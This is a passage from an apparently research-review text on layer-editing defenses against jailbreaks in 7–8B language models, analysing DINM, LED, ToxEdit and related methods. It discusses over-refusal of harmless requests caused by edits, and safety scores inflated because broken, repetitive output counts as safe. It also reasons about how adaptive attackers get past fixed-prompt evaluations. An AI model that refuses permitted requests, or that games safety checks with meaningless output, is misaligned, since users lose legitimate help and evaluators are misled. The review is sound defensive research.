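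This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who concluded that jailbreaks mainly interfere with late layers. But Zhao and colleagues compared each jailbreak prompt with an almost identical prompt that the model refused, while Gao and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plain harmful requests. A page of role-play differs from a one-line question in length, vocabulary and format, and those differences would show up in low layers even if the attack failed. A larger sample makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove this problem. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed attempts by the same attack would remove it.

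Gao and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of harmful requests in random directions and recorded the distance at which the model stopped refusing. At layer 0, refusals dropped sharply at distances between 10 and 20, and deeper layers needed larger pushes. They infer that deep layers are harder to attack. But they measured absolute distance, and hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same push is proportionally smaller in deeper layers. Dividing the distance by the length of the hidden state would make the comparison fairer.

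More recent work scores layers by how well they separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied eight models, including versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They reduced each layer's output to 20 numbers per prompt and trained a small classifier on those numbers. The classifiers worked well from early layers onward, but Kadali and Papalexakis don't treat this as evidence that those layers cause jailbreaks. A layer can carry a signal that the model never uses, and the signal here could partly be the style of jailbreak prompts rather than their harmfulness.

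They also tested bypassing, for each prompt, every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, that someone had already modified to remove refusal. The method blocked 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. Bypassing only the attention parts of those layers blocked 61 jailbreak prompts.

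However, truncated, repetitive or incoherent text counted as a blocked attack. Since this model had lost its refusals, many of the 78 may have been broken answers. The good result on harmless prompts doesn't rule this out, because the method skips layers only when they look suspicious and may have skipped few for those prompts. Skipping the same layers on harmless prompts would show whether those layers do anything specific to jailbreaks. The test also did not include optimized attacks such as GCG and PAIR.

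Together, these studies make it likely that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests well before the last layers. The studies don't agree on an exact range, and the signal is probably spread over many layers.

### Which layers write the answer

The late layers have more to do with wording. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that copying the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers into the pretrained Llama-3-8B made its answers much more logical, but the model still couldn't refuse malicious questions. Copying the safety layers and all the layers before them instead didn't improve its answers. In these models, then, the later layers contribute a lot to giving a sensible answer but can't produce refusals without the right input from earlier layers.

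This helps explain why DINM and Layer-AdvPatcher selected layers near the top of the network. Layer-AdvPatcher scores layers by looking for words of agreement, which become readable only in late layers. DINM compares the hidden states of two finished answers, so it is likely to find layers where the model represents the next words. On Mistral-7B it chose the 32nd layer for all 1,350 test prompts. On Llama-2-7B it chose the 29th for 1,147 prompts, the 30th for 182 and the 32nd for 21.

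Wang and colleagues, who developed DINM, suggest that different kinds of malicious input trigger toxicity in the same region. That would explain why an edit made for one category of harm also protected against the others. But for Mistral-7B, the search returned the last layer for every prompt, so it may not be responding to the prompts at all, and always editing the last layer would have given the same results. If the search only reflected the growth of hidden states with depth, it should have chosen the 32nd layer for Llama-2-7B too, but it chose a different one.

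### Where an edit works best

Wang and colleagues repeated DINM on a randomly chosen layer to check whether the search was useful. The scores below are the average share of safe answers across their five measures. All the models received DINM's added safety sentence.

| Share of safe answers (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety sentence, no edit | 71.64 | 64.75 |
| Edit to a random layer | 67.88 | 80.26 |
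| Edit to the layer DINM chose | 96.55 | 88.59 |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, editing a random layer gave about two thirds of the improvement over the sentence alone. The search added another 8 points, a useful gain but smaller than one would expect if harmful content were confined to one layer.

The Mistral-7B result looks much better for DINM, with a random layer scoring almost 29 points lower than DINM's choice, but that layer was probably layer 1. An appendix table reports edits to three layers, and its row for layer 1 matches the random-layer row in every column. Layers 15 and 31 did better, at 76.73% and 77.57%. The headline comparison is therefore between DINM's choice and the worst layer tested, which did worse than no edit.

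Wang and colleagues conclude that editing closer to the toxic layer works better. Their results follow that order, but layers 15 and 31 are less than one point apart, while the 32nd layer is 19 points ahead of its neighbor. A gradual increase in toxicity wouldn't produce such a jump. Something about the last layer itself seems to matter, perhaps that no later layer can weaken the change before it reaches the output. The training settings may also matter. The paper lists one set for Mistral-7B, with ten training steps on the 32nd layer. If the other layers got the same ten steps, some may have needed more.

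Zhao and colleagues also used Mistral-7B to test LED on six sets of layers. These scores are attack success rates, so lower is better, except for MT-Bench, where higher is better.

| Edited layers | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) | GPTFuzzer (%) | DeepInception (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 39.9 | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 43.0 | 7.13 |
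| 26 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 6.78 |

LED's effectiveness depends on which layers are edited. Editing only layer 4 stopped most attacks, while editing only layer 26 stopped few. Editing layers 2 to 9 gave the lowest success rates for every attack except DeepInception, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score the most. Editing a mixture of early and middle layers scored 0.44 points higher on MT-Bench and protected almost as well.

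In Zhao and colleagues' removal test, layer 13 contributed little to refusal. Yet editing that layer alone protected the model nearly as well as editing layer 4 did, and reduced its utility less. Evidently, a layer that isn't needed for refusal can still be a good place to train more refusal.

Editing layers 2–6 together with 26–28 did worse than editing layer 4 alone against three of the four attacks, which is odd because the larger set includes layer 4. This may be because layers 26–28 sit just below LED's target layers, 29–31, so training can make the refusal readable at the targets mostly by changing layers 26–28. The early layers would then change less, and edits to those layers seem to be the ones that carry over to jailbreak prompts. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and without repeated runs, some of the difference may be noise.

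Late edits failed for LED but worked for DINM on versions of the same model, possibly because the two methods train on different prompts. LED trains on plain harmful requests, but by the late layers a jailbreak prompt's hidden states have moved away from those of a refused request. LED's edit to layer 26 may therefore respond to a pattern that jailbreak prompts no longer produce at that depth. DINM trains on an attack prompt, so its late edit responds to hidden states that the attack has already altered. Training LED's layer 26 on jailbreak prompts would be an easy way to test this explanation.

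If this is right, the best layer depends on the data and the kind of edit as well as on the model. Gao and colleagues have evidence from a different kind of intervention. Their defense leaves the weights alone and pulls extreme values in the hidden states back toward the average:

$$x' = \alpha\,\tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big) + \mu$$

Here $x$ is one number in a hidden state, $\mu$ is the layer's average, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the function limits $x$. An automatic search looked for combinations of layers and settings that blocked attacks while changing few layers. It mainly chose layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. These are again early and middle layers, this time chosen by measuring the results of intervening there. On Vicuna-7B, the share of GCG prompts blocked rose from 4% to 100%, but the share of AutoDAN prompts blocked rose only from 6%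 to 44%.

### Does finding a behavior tell an editor where to edit?

Research on factual editing had already questioned the link between location and editing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer mattered for recalling each fact, then edited the fact with ROME at various layers. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

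$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, a layer with a strong tracing effect for a given fact should also have a high rewrite score for it.

ROME's edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located a fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits within that range still changed them.

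Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks. Causal tracing predicted editing success to some extent in one of them, which they designed to resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject and making the true answer the goal. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

The choice of layer still matters, but much of its effect probably comes from the last layer, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer tested. ROME stores the new fact at the subject's name and relies on attention in later layers to carry it to the end of the prompt, and no layers follow the last one. DELMAN ties a refusal to a harmful word in much the same way, so it also needs later layers. That gives a mechanical reason for editing layers 7 and 8, whether or not the model detects harm there. DINM doesn't depend on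 a single word, which may be why it could succeed in the last layer.

Random-layer tests can mislead too. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers). Following an earlier method, they used classifiers to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model more truthful, while the same edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this difference is strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

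Then they replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained on pairs of true and false answers. Training the chosen heads now worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did training many of the random sets. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective, though none of the five had scored well with the classifiers. The chosen heads had originally done better because the fixed vectors were a weak edit that happened to suit them.

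These results concern facts and truthfulness, not refusal, so they don't prove that the same holds for jailbreak defenses. But the evidence on refusal is similar. Editing layer 13 worked well in LED, although removing that layer had suggested it was unimportant, and DELMAN worked in layers chosen without a search. The failures at layer 26 for LED and layer 1 for DINM are consistent with this, because Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters. They doubted only that the layer can be chosen by measuring where something is stored.

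DINM would be well suited to testing whether the layer's location matters in Llama-2-7B, because its search doesn't always choose the same layer in that model. For the 203 prompts where it chose the 30th or 32nd layer, one could compare an edit to that layer with an edit to the 29th, training each until it stops improving. If the 29th did equally well, searching separately for each prompt would be unnecessary. Until someone runs such a test, a defender should choose layers by editing several candidates and measuring the results, using a toxic score only to shorten the list.

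## 2025 and 2026: over-refusal and broken answers after editing

A defender who compares edits only by how many attacks they stop may choose one that makes the model refuse too much, or one that damages it so badly that it can't write a harmful answer. Papers from 2025 and 2026 found both problems in edited models. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and several were from 2023, so the scores may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026.

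### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Wang and colleagues had already noticed over-refusal when they introduced DINM in 2024. They asked edited models a harmless question, which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. Instead of answering The Hague, the models usually replied "I am sorry" and added that they had no opinions or biases. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusals to overfitting, meaning that the edited model imitates the answer it trained on even where that answer doesn't fit. Every safe answer in their data opens with an apology, because they told GPT-4 to write them that way.

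A little algebra shows how training on one refusal can affect other prompts. DINM edits the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ in one layer, and every prompt passes through that matrix. Let $k$ be the vector that enters it on the attack prompt, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. One training step of size $\eta$ adds $-\eta\,g k^{\top}$ to the matrix. For a harmless prompt with the vector $k'$, the output then changes by

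$$(-\eta\, g k^{\top})\,k' = -\eta\,(k \cdot k')\,g$$

The update also pushes the harmless prompt toward refusal, in proportion to how much its vector overlaps with the attack's. If $k = (1, 0)$ and $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$, the harmless prompt gets 60% of the push. Only a prompt whose vector is at right angles to $k$ is unaffected. Real training adds up many such updates over many tokens, but the same principle applies.

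DINM probably makes the overlap larger than necessary, because it ends harmful and harmless prompts with the same safety sentence. The sentence begins, "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer", but the edit trains the model to refuse immediately after it.

DINM's loss includes a KL term that protects the answer to one harmless question. Removing this term changed TriviaQA accuracy only slightly, from 47.53% to 46.05% on Mistral-7B and from 53.37% to 54.75% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, both 2023 models. One question evidently doesn't protect much, perhaps because it restrains the edit only for vectors similar to its own.

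Some of DINM's utility loss comes from the added sentence rather than the edit. Adding the sentence without editing the model lowered Mistral-7B's TriviaQA accuracy from 51.24% to 40.82%, which is below its accuracy with the full method. A second sentence that mentioned safety more explicitly gave better protection but reduced general performance more.

The size of the loss also depends on which example the editor uses. Wang and colleagues edited Mistral-7B with three different examples and got TriviaQA accuracies of 44.56%, 47.53% and 36.56%. Their main comparison uses the second score, the highest of the three. The loss could therefore be about 4 points or about 15, and a defender would have to test the edited model to find out.

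### How over-refusal compares with the attacks prevented

Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that an edit cuts the ASR from 50% to 10% while raising over-refusal by 2 percentage points. Per 1,000 requests,

$$\text{harmful answers prevented} = 1 \times (0.50 - 0.10) = 0.4$$

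$$\text{harmless requests turned away} = 999 \times 0.02 \approx 20$$

The edit turns away about 50 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful answers prevented per 1,000 requests | Harmless requests turned away per 1,000 | Turned away for each one prevented |
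|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 20 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 in 21 | 19 | 19 | 1 |

The edit may still be worthwhile. A person who gets a needless refusal can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while a harmful answer might contribute to a serious crime. In the 1-in-1,000 case, the edit is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 50 needless refusals. That seems plausible for instructions on making a weapon, but less so for a rude joke.

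The calculation assumes that over-refusal rises by 2 points across all harmless requests. But over-refusal benchmarks use only harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are a small part of ordinary traffic. If one harmless request in 50 sounds dangerous, and over-refusal rises by 2 points only among those, the edited model refuses about 0.4 more harmless requests per 1,000 instead of 20 more. A defender therefore needs separate over-refusal rates for ordinary requests and for requests that resemble harmful ones.

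Circuit breakers increased refusals of harmless conversations on Llama-3-8B by 4 percentage points, which would mean about 40 more refusals per 1,000 harmless requests.

### Benchmarks of requests that only sound harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, such as killing time or buying a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a fictional character's private details. It also has 200 harmful questions that differ from the harmless ones by small changes, such as killing a person instead of a Python process. The harmful questions help identify models that score well on the harmless ones only because they never refuse.

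Röttger and colleagues read all the answers themselves and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might say that killing time is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time at an airport. Any direct attempt to answer counts as compliance, even if it is inaccurate.

Their results show how easily a safety measure can cause over-refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a 2023 model, fully or partly refused 1.6% of the harmless questions, but 18.8% when a system prompt told it to be safe. For Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, the figure was 59.6% with its original system prompt and 29.6% without it. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models are too sensitive to particular words. XSTest would therefore be a good test for DELMAN, which deliberately ties particular words to refusals. It might also be relevant to the question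 about the court, which contains the word "Criminal".

By 2024, XSTest had become too easy for some models. Llama-3-70B, for instance, answered nearly all its harmless questions properly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, produced a larger and harder set automatically:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories.
2. It rewrote each request as five harmless ones that a cautious model might still refuse.
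3. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on the results, and a request stayed in the benchmark only if a majority considered it safe.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including one about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries. A hard subset consists of about 1,000 of these prompts that at least three leading models refused. Another 600 prompts are harmful and serve the same purpose as XSTest's contrasts.

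On the hard subset, Llama-2-7B refused 87.4% of the prompts, Llama-3-8B 69.3% and Llama-3.1-8B 31.0%. These rates are much higher than users would see in practice, because Cui and colleagues selected prompts that models refused. Llama-2-7B, one of the two models used in most tests of layer editing, already refuses so many of these prompts that an edit could hardly make its score worse. A model such as Llama-3.1-8B would be much better for detecting new over-refusal.

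Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They then added several jailbreak defenses to GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-70B, and most of the defenses increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Showing the model examples of refusals in its prompt blocked more harmful requests than any other defense on both models, but also caused the most over-refusal. None of these defenses edits weights, but the result is a good reason not to judge any defense by its ASR alone.

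### What the editing papers measured instead

The papers that introduced DINM, LED and DELMAN report no scores on XSTest or OR-Bench. They report general measures of utility instead, mainly TriviaQA and summarization for DINM and MT-Bench for LED and DELMAN. Layer-AdvPatcher's evidence about harmless requests comes from Just-Eval. OR-Bench appeared in May 2024, too late for DINM and probably for the first version of LED, but XSTest had been available since August 2023.

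Zhao and colleagues at least knew about the risk. They rejected editing only the early layers, partly because it made Mistral-7B refuse harmless requests. Several papers on rival methods did measure over-refusal. Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT with XSTest, and Zou and colleagues counted refusals in real conversations.

General utility tests can almost entirely fail to detect over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses on diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order. Two of the defenses raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points, even though the models refused under 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. One of the two was Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt. The models were not edited and were not the usual kind of language model, but edited models could show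 the same gap.

Needless refusals and wrong answers both lower a model's score on TriviaQA and MT-Bench, so a drop doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge or became too cautious. LED's large MT-Bench loss in the 2025 retest, for example, could have come from either.

### ToxEdit: applying the edit only to suspicious prompts

In May 2025, Lu and colleagues introduced ToxEdit, their successor to DINM, in response to this problem, which they call over-editing. Their example is a model that refuses to explain how to aim a slingshot better. They argue that SafeEdit, the benchmark that came with DINM, needed a test of ordinary instructions, because these resemble the editing task more closely than trivia or summarization do.

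Their added test compares the answers that a model gives before and after the edit. For a set $Q$ of harmless requests,

$$\text{DL} = \operatorname{mean}_{q \in Q}\ \text{Sim}\big(f_{\text{edited}}([S; q]),\ f_{\text{original}}([S; q])\big)$$

where $S$ is a safety prompt and Sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, using a small language model. DL stands for defense locality. Lu and colleagues multiply it by 100, so 100 means that the edit left the meaning of the answers unchanged.

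ToxEdit sends a prompt through its edited copy of $W_{\text{out}}$ only if a linear classifier labels the prompt harmful. All other prompts go through the original matrix. The classifier reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Lu and colleagues trained it on 2,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 harmful ones, some plain and some with jailbreak wrappings. They tested it at different layers and used the best one. Layers 10 to 15 gave nearly perfect results on all three models they tested, which fits the earlier evidence that models detect harm well before the last layers. They dropped DINM's KL term because harmless prompts are supposed to bypass the edited copy.

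The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) and for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (both 2023). The safety column gives the average of SafeEdit's four generalization measures.

| | Safe answers (%) | DL | Fluency | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 32.97 | – | 7.89 | 64.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, DINM | 99.40 | 3.92 | 1.20 | 62.98 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToxEdit | 98.55 | 95.36 | 8.07 | 62.69 |
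| Llama-2-7B, original | 43.51 | – | 7.66 | 55.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, DINM | 86.74 | 13.55 | 3.43 | 53.37 |
| Llama-2-7B, ToxEdit | 98.68 | 98.02 | 7.56 | 53.73 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 20.63 | – | 7.41 | 59.18 |
| Mistral-7B, DINM | 73.95 | 66.16 | 6.69 | 59.57 |
| Mistral-7B, ToxEdit | 97.96 | 94.62 | 7.22 | 59.35 |

DINM hardly changed TriviaQA accuracy (last column) on any of the models, but after editing, the two Llama models' answers to harmless requests had almost nothing in common with the originals. TriviaQA accuracy alone therefore understates DINM's side effects. Accuracy may have stayed nearly the same because a trivia answer is only a few words long, so a model can get it right even if the text after it is incoherent.

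The fluency scores suggest that much of the text did fall apart. Fluency here is the entropy of the short phrases in an answer,

$$-\sum_k P(k)\log_2 P(k)$$

where $P(k)$ is how often phrase $k$ occurs as a share of all phrases. Entropy falls as an answer repeats itself. A score of 7.89 corresponds to about 240 different phrases that are equally common, and a score of 1.20 to only two or three. By this measure, DINM's typical answer on Llama-3-8B was one short loop.

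The published examples show both refusals and repetitive loops. Llama-3-8B with DINM kept repeating that it was sorry when asked what to feed a sick girlfriend. Llama-2-7B with DINM refused to compare Python with JavaScript and called the question unreasonable. Mistral-7B with DINM fell into a loop about being "AI developed by AI" when asked to draw a house using text characters.

DINM's better DL score on Mistral-7B may come from smaller weight changes. Wang and colleagues' original DINM paper used a learning rate 50 times lower for Mistral-7B than for Llama-2-7B. Lu and colleagues say they kept the original settings for all the methods they compared.

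### What the detector contributes

ToxEdit handles harmless requests well because its detector keeps most of them away from the edited matrix. When Lu and colleagues removed the detector and sent every prompt through that matrix, Llama-3-8B's safety score rose slightly, from 98.55% to 99.29%, but DL fell from 95.36 to 6.71. The edit itself is therefore about as damaging as DINM's.

These two DL scores allow a rough estimate of how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a harmless prompt scores 100 if it takes the original path and 6.71 if it takes the edited one. An average of 95.36 would then mean about 5% of harmless prompts took the wrong path, or 50 in every 1,000, compared with 20 in the example above. The estimate is too high if answers vary slightly for other reasons, such as random sampling.

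The error rate could be much higher on unfamiliar prompts. When Lu and colleagues trained the detector on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from a different dataset, protection on SafeEdit stayed near 100%, but DL fell to about 65. By the same calculation, nearly 40% of the harmless prompts would have taken the wrong path. Leaving jailbreak prompts out of the detector's training data lowered the safety score to 84.93%.

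The harmless requests in the DL test were also easy, because SafeEdit takes them from a general set of instructions, such as writing an apology to a customer whose order is late. Lu and colleagues didn't use XSTest or OR-Bench, so their results don't cover harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A detector that reacts to dangerous words could score 95 on DL and still fail badly on XSTest.

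It's also unclear why ToxEdit needs the edited matrix. If the detector already identifies harmful prompts, the software around the model could return a fixed refusal. A harmless prompt misclassified as harmful would then get a clear refusal instead of an answer that might loop, and the defender wouldn't have to train a second matrix. Lu and colleagues compared ToxEdit only with other editing methods, so they didn't test this simpler option. They acknowledge that ToxEdit still sometimes produces repeated sentences.

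### February 2026: stronger edits, more repetition

Lu and colleagues noticed that repetitive answers to attacks still counted as safe, but they didn't measure how often this happened. Dong and colleagues measured it in February 2026. They tested two editing methods, DINM and FT-M, on six models: Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B from 2023, Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-7B from 2024, and Qwen3-8B from 2025. FT-M fine-tunes weights on an attack and a safe answer without first searching for a toxic layer.

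They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, to judge whether each answer was unsafe. They used a separate program to detect severe repetition, such as one word dominating the answer, phrases repeated through most of it, or a loop at the end. Their example of a broken answer repeats only the word "Car".

In their first experiment, Dong and colleagues applied DINM with ten training steps and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, then tested the edited models on 50 attacks from SafeEdit. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable repetition. The researchers call it pseudo-detoxification when a model stops giving harmful answers because it no longer gives meaningful ones.

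They then varied the strength of the edit, using five learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ and between 1 and 15 training steps. Higher learning rates and more steps generally reduced unsafe answers and increased repetition. On Mistral-7B, a high learning rate removed nearly all unsafe answers but left the output highly repetitive. With a low rate, unsafe answers fell gradually with more steps, but the improvement leveled off before the model was safe. FT-M showed the same trade-off, and it made even Qwen2-7B repetitive.

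Dong and colleagues counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures and chose the settings with the fewest. The best settings for DINM differed widely between models. Mistral-7B needed two steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, while Qwen2-7B needed 13 steps at ten times that rate. Results with the chosen settings also changed considerably when Dong and colleagues switched to a different set of English attacks, drawn partly from another benchmark. A defender who tunes an edit on one set of prompts should therefore check it on another.

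The failure count may be somewhat too high. In the examples that Wang and colleagues published, the edited Mistral-7B often began with a clear refusal and then said over and over that the request was illegal. The repetition program could flag such an answer along with "Car. Car. Car.", although the refusal still gives the user a reason. However, the program detects only extreme repetition, so it would miss an answer that is varied but meaningless.

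### More edits and more languages

Ten DINM edits in a row, each for a different attack from SafeEdit, made only Llama-2-7B steadily safer. The other models failed in different ways:

| Model | What happened over the ten edits |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Early edits also helped against attacks not yet edited, but results got worse after more than eight |
| Ministral-8B | Unsafe answers increased, without repetition |
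| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B | Repetition increased severely |

Dong and colleagues used the settings that had given each model the fewest failures after a single edit, so overly strong individual edits don't easily explain the damage. They tried only one random order of attacks. Another order might have done less damage, but a defender who patches attacks as they appear can't choose the order.

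The algebra of a single edit suggests why this happens. Each edit also pushes other prompts somewhat toward refusal, and these pushes add up over repeated edits. This could explain the repetition, but not the result for Ministral-8B, where later edits seem to have undone some of the protection from earlier ones.

Dong and colleagues also translated 100 English test cases into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Bengali and Thai, and edited and tested the models in each of the nine languages. Only Qwen2-7B edited with DINM improved consistently. On the other models, DINM's protection was much weaker in languages with less training data, such as Bengali and Hindi, and some edits to Ministral-8B made it less safe.

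For Qwen2-7B, the study gives exact counts of unsafe answers to the 100 attacks in English and Chinese:

| Qwen2-7B | Before editing | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and tested in English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Edited and tested in Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| Edited in English, tested in Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

FT-M had almost no effect when the edit was in Chinese, but an English edit halved the number of unsafe answers in Chinese. One likely reason is that Dong and colleagues chose the training settings using English prompts. If so, those settings may partly explain the poor results in languages other than English, and tuning them separately for each language might help.

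Two human annotators checked Gemini's decisions on Qwen2-7B and agreed with at least 95% of them. Dong and colleagues chose this model because it produced the least repetition, so the agreement shows that Gemini can distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer, but doesn't show how it classifies gibberish.

### How gibberish can count as safe

A safety classifier checks only whether a text contains harmful content, so it correctly labels "Car. Car. Car." as safe. Researchers make a mistake when they then treat the share of safe labels as the share of attacks that the model properly refused.

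Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit's classifier by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 1,800 answers that human experts had labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier was about 97% accurate on those two labels, but it had no label for broken text. Some attacks made models return nothing, and Wang and colleagues treated these empty answers as neutral. But an answer that repeats one word isn't empty, so it can still count as a success.

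An invented comparison shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a defender tries a mild edit and a strong edit on 100 attacks:

| | Clear refusals | Broken answers | Harmful answers | Share labeled safe | Failures, as Dong and colleagues count them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild edit | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| Strong edit | 40 | 55 | 5 | 95% | 60 |

The strong edit produces a much higher share of safe labels, mostly because it damages the model. It does prevent more harmful answers, and someone who cares only about that might prefer it. But a developer who tuned the learning rate to maximize this share would tend to choose settings that damage the model more.

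This makes some of DINM's published scores doubtful, most clearly the 99.40% on Llama-3-8B. Lu and colleagues measured the edited model's fluency on harmless requests, not attacks, but it scored 1.20, so it was unlikely to write coherent refusals to attacks either. The 99.40% is probably very weak evidence about whether DINM can teach that model to refuse.

The 86.74% score on Llama-2-7B-Chat probably includes some broken answers too. Wang and colleagues obtained it with ten steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$. In Dong and colleagues' first experiment, the same settings caused noticeable repetition in every model except Qwen2-7B. The 96.84% score on Mistral-7B looks more trustworthy, because the learning rate was 50 times lower and most of the published answers start with recognizable refusals. Finding out how far each score should fall would require rereading the original answers.

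Other methods could have the same problem, because any judge that checks only for harm will count nonsense as a failed attack. LED and DELMAN mostly kept reasonable MT-Bench scores, so they can't have broken the models' answers in general. But a model could still answer ordinary prompts well and produce nonsense on attack prompts, where the edit has the strongest effect. Phrase matching, by contrast, counts nonsense as a successful attack.

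Over-refusal scores can also hide broken answers. For the full set of 80,000 prompts, Cui and colleagues detect refusals by keyword, and a loop about "AI developed by AI" might contain none of the keywords. A badly damaged model could then appear to resist attacks and answer harmless questions. Reporting separate shares of refusals, meaningful answers and broken text for both harmful and harmless prompts would prevent this.

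## Attackers who adapt to the edited model

Separating real refusals from broken answers would make an attack success rate (ASR) more accurate, but it would still cover only the prompts in the test. Real attackers can see that a prompt has failed and try another. Most published scores for layer editing probably come from prompts made for the unedited model, so they are weak evidence of how well an edit would resist someone who keeps trying new prompts.

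### Why a low ASR on old prompts isn't an upper limit

Suppose that a researcher attacks the original model and finds a jailbreak prompt $x_i$ for each of $N$ harmful requests, then tries the same prompts on the edited model $f_E$. Let $X_i$ be all the prompts that an attacker could write for request $i$. With the judge $c$ returning 1 for a harmful answer,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_E(x_i),\,y_i\big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{x \in X_i}\ c\big(f_E(x),\,y_i\big)$$

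The right side is the share of requests for which at least one prompt works. It can't be lower than the left side, because $x_i$ is one of the prompts in $X_i$, but it can be much higher. If the ASR on old prompts is 10%, an attacker with unlimited tries will therefore succeed on at least 10% of requests.

Real attackers have limited time, so their success depends on their budget. If each new prompt has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts works is $1 - 0.98^n$:

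| Prompts tried | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

The 2% figure is invented, and the independence assumption favors the attacker, since a model may refuse some requests however people word them. But the calculation also leaves out what an adaptive attacker would learn from failed attempts.

A defense's measured success can vary a lot between benchmarks even when attackers don't adapt to it. Wang and colleagues, who developed DELMAN, retested LED on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model. GCG succeeded on 3% of HarmBench requests and 34% of JailbreakBench requests. Without a defense, the rates were similar, at 92% and 89%. The most likely reason for the gap is that LED had trained on the HarmBench requests.

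Fixed prompts are still enough to rule out weak defenses. DINM left more than a fifth of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to unfamiliar attack prompts unsafe, and Layer-AdvPatcher barely reduced harmfulness on Mistral-7B. LED and DELMAN did much better on fixed prompts, so adaptive tests matter most for them.

### How the four papers ran their attacks

| Method | Attacks | Rerun on the edited model? | Attacker's resources | Attack aimed at the edit? |
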